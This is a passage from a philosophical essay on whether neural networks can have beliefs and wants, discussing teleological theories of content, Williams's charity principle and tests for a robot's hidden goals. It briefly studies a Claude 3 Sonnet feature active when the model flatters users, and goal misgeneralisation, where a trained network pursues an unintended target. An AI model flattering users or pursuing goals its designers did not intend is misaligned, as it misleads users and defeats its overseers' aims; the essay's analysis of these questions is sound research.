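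Inherited meanings could explain how a model has beliefs about rain, but it is harder to see how they would give it wants. According to the use principle, an agent wants whatever its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true, and such a model's actions are utterances. If it advises a user to plant a tree, the results may include a tree, a grateful user, a high rating and a plausible piece of text, and it might want any of these. Many language models now also operate other software by writing commands, which gives an interpreter more evidence. If a model orders a tree and later checks whether it arrived, a want for plausible text would not easily explain what it did.

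Chalmers discusses another feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters its user. The feature might be part of a goal, "I will be sycophantic", or it might only mark a trait of the model's behaviour, since a person can flatter without having that goal or even the concept of flattery. If amplifying the feature produced more flattery, that would fit both readings. To make a case for a goal, a researcher would have to show that the feature helps the model choose *how* to flatter, for example by leading it to change tactics when the first compliment doesn't work.

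### What training selected

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Biologists say its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals survive and the noise did not. Teleological theories similarly explain a state's content by what the state was selected for. Chalmers notes that such theories give special weight to correlations in the environment where a creature evolved, or possibly where it learned. For a network, training could fill the role of evolution, since it keeps the changes that improve the network's score.

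These theories are attractive mainly because they can explain mistakes. Suppose training shaped a state because it became active when rabbits were in the picture and the network used it to answer correctly. The state's function is then to respond to rabbits. If a cat in long grass activates it, the state has misfired, and we don't have to say that it was about rabbits-or-cats-in-long-grass.

They also have a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, imagines that chance assembles an exact physical duplicate of a woman called Sally in a universe with no other living things. None of the duplicate's states has a history, so none has a function. Williams concludes that the duplicate's experiences don't represent anything as red or round, although he admits that it takes him some effort to resist thinking that they do. Similarly, if a network's random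 weights happened to match a trained network's, it would have the same activations and behaviour for every input, but on this theory none of its states would be about anything.

If content depends on a network's history, activations can't settle it even in principle, because two networks could share all their activations and have different histories. But developers can keep the training data and save copies of the weights during training, which gives them a much more complete record than evolution left. They can also train the network again with one thing changed, which shows what the training was sensitive to.

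Beliefs fit this theory better than goals do. The mouse in the maze was rewarded in training for reaching cheese that was always near the top right corner. If a network wants whatever its training rewarded, the mouse wants cheese even when it walks past some on its way to an empty corner. No trained network could have the wrong goal, because its goal would by definition be whatever its training rewarded.

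Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which a network keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to something other than what its designers meant to reward. On the theory just described, this never happens. The mouse in the corner, for example, is still pursuing cheese and failing to get it. Yet the mouse has no trouble finding the corner, and we can predict its route better by assuming that it is trying to get there. Calling this kind of behaviour a malfunction also wouldn't make a more powerful network any safer.

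A teleological theorist can avoid this by asking what each state contributed, instead of what the whole network gained. People probably like sugar because their ancestors needed the calories, but that doesn't mean a child eating a biscuit wants calories or descendants. Similarly, training may have favoured a state in the mouse because it steered the mouse towards the corner, where the cheese was. The mouse would then want the corner, and misgeneralisation would be possible after all.

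But steering towards the cheese would have earned exactly the same rewards as steering towards the corner. Looking inside the network does help here, because it can show how a state helped to earn them. The cheese was part of what made the state successful if the state takes its input from the channels that track the cheese, but not if it responds only to the layout of the maze. This can distinguish the cheese from the corner, but not from the reward that always followed the cheese, since the state improved the score by leading to both.

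### Williams's twisted readings

Williams combines a teleological theory with an updated version of Lewis's principle of charity. The teleological theory applies first, to perception and action. A perceptual state has a certain content if its function is to be caused by a situation of that kind, and an intention's content similarly depends on what its function is to bring about. The subject's other attitudes are then whichever ones make her most rational, given her evidence and how she is disposed to act. Williams means substantive rationality, which requires not only consistency but also believing what her evidence supports and wanting what she has reason to want.

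Williams needs the second stage because functions don't exclude permuted readings. Suppose a state in Sally's visual system has the function of being caused by one thing being to the left of another. A permuted reading swaps each object for its proxy and adjusts the relation "left of" to match. The original situation and the permuted one can't occur without each other, so a state with the function of being caused by one also has the function of being caused by the other. A theory of functions could avoid this only by distinguishing between situations that necessarily occur together, and Williams didn't want to assume that it can.

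This also affects Chalmers's proposal that Karl's thoughts about distant places inherit their contents from perception. The proposal needs perception to fix what the *parts* of a perceptual state refer to, but Williams's theory fixes only the content of the whole state. Another rival relation matches ordinary distance everywhere near Karl but differs from it far away. Williams points out that "near" can include the surroundings of all Karl's ancestors, so the history of selection fits both relations. For a network, "near" could include everything in the training data.

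Williams uses reasonableness to choose between the remaining readings. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. On a permuted reading, which Williams calls "twisted", her concepts pick out bizarre properties that couldn't explain what she sees. Because she is trying to explain it in terms of those properties, the twisted reading makes her less reasonable than the ordinary one does. Williams concludes that the ordinary reading is correct.

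The philosopher Imogen Dickie replied with a story in which a demon hits the balls wherever it likes with a tennis racquet. The redness of the balls explains nothing there either, so the ordinary reading seems to lose its advantage, although Sally is surely still thinking about the ball in front of her. Williams answers that Sally is reasoning well from misleading data. Her explanation is good but false, and her way of reasoning is good because it works well in normal worlds, where properties like redness do explain things. That is plausible for Sally, but it is less clear what a normal world would be for a network that has only ever existed in a simulation, where a programmer may decide by hand where each ball goes.

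In Williams's theory, the kind of reading depends on how the subject works inside. If a creature thinks in something like sentences, a reading assigns contents to the parts that work like words. If it thinks in something like maps, the reading assigns contents to parts of the maps. He means this to cover octopuses, aliens and future AI as well as people. Block's conversation machine can't share Sally's beliefs, because it has nothing inside that corresponds to her states. Much of what researchers have discovered about networks concerns how they work inside, such as the Othello network's record of the board. But once researchers know the format, Williams selects the correct reading by the subject's evidence and dispositions to act, so further details of its activations matter only if they bear on those.

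The theory does well with the cases that defeated simpler theories. If training gave the drinker's "outcome observed" state the function of responding to coffee, the state can't be about tea. A reading on which the drinker sees coffee but keeps expecting tea makes the drinker a bad reasoner, which counts against that reading. Like Davidson's charity, the theory also rejects the reading on which the robot on the grid wants to avoid G.

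### Would charity notice a strange want?

Charity, the rule that an interpreter should attribute reasonable wants, may exclude too much. Suppose a robot waters the plants in an office. It might want the plants to be healthy, or it might want the soil to be wet and not care about the plants. Both readings make the robot rational and fit every watering. A charitable interpreter will choose healthy plants, since wet soil is hardly a reasonable thing to want for its own sake. But a researcher who inspects a network for its goals is often looking for exactly the kind of want that charity excludes.

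If she treats charity as a starting assumption, she can put the bias into numbers. Suppose she considers the ordinary want a hundred times more likely than the strange one. She replaces the plants with plastic ones and the robot goes on watering, which she judges ten times more likely if it wants wet soil than if it has the ordinary want. The ordinary want is still ten times more likely. A second independent result as strong as the first would make the two equally likely, and a third would put the strange want ahead.

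Lewis and Williams can reply that this misunderstands their principle, which is about what makes a reading correct, not how a researcher should bet before she has finished testing. Lewis uses charity to choose among readings that fit equally well, and on Williams's theory the evidence already includes everything the robot is disposed to do, such as what it would do with plastic plants, before charity is applied. If two readings still agree about every possible situation, then on their view there is no hidden strange want that we could overlook by using charity. The objection would therefore apply only to researchers who use charity in place of tests they haven't run.

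The reply is good as far as it goes, but dispositions sometimes leave more for charity to settle. When the robot waters a plastic fern, one reading is that it wants wet soil and is acting sensibly. Another is that it wants healthy plants and mistakes the fern for a living one. The first attributes an odd want and the second an odd belief, and the interpreter has to decide which is worse. The activations can help. If the robot has a state that distinguishes living plants from plastic ones, and that state is working while it waters the fern, the second reading implies that the robot wants healthy plants but is acting irrationally.

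Lewis's principle also allows for lives unlike the interpreter's. It asks what would be reasonable for someone who has lived the subject's life, so it requires the interpreter to attribute errors to a person whom others have deceived. A network's life is presumably its training. If all of the robot's rewards had come from a moisture sensor in the soil, it might be reasonable for the robot to want wet soil. But people have no settled views about what anyone ought to want after a life like that. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* makes a related point about lions, whose interests differ greatly from ours. A correct interpretation of a lion should surely depend on the lion's interests and not on the interpreter's. We have some independent idea of a lion's interests because we know what it needs to stay alive, but a network may not need anything in that sense.

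Schwarz suggests replacing the general rule that other people share our basic desires with a list of specific rules, such as that people don't have a basic desire for mud. Because these rules are only about people, they wouldn't prejudice us against finding strange wants in a network, but they wouldn't help us find its wants either.

Williams could instead rely on how an attributed want responds to reasons. In his example, a creature without language watches its sheep enter a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh. Williams thinks we can credit it with a desire for exactly eleven sheep in the pen, and not just an automatic reaction, partly because the desire would change if the flock did. An interpreter can use this test without sharing the want. She could tell the robot that wet soil is rotting the roots and see whether it waters less. If it does, it probably cares about the plants. If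 it keeps watering as before, it may want wet soil for its own sake, or it may want nothing and water from habit. The test can't distinguish between these two readings, because an agent doesn't hold a basic desire for any further reason.
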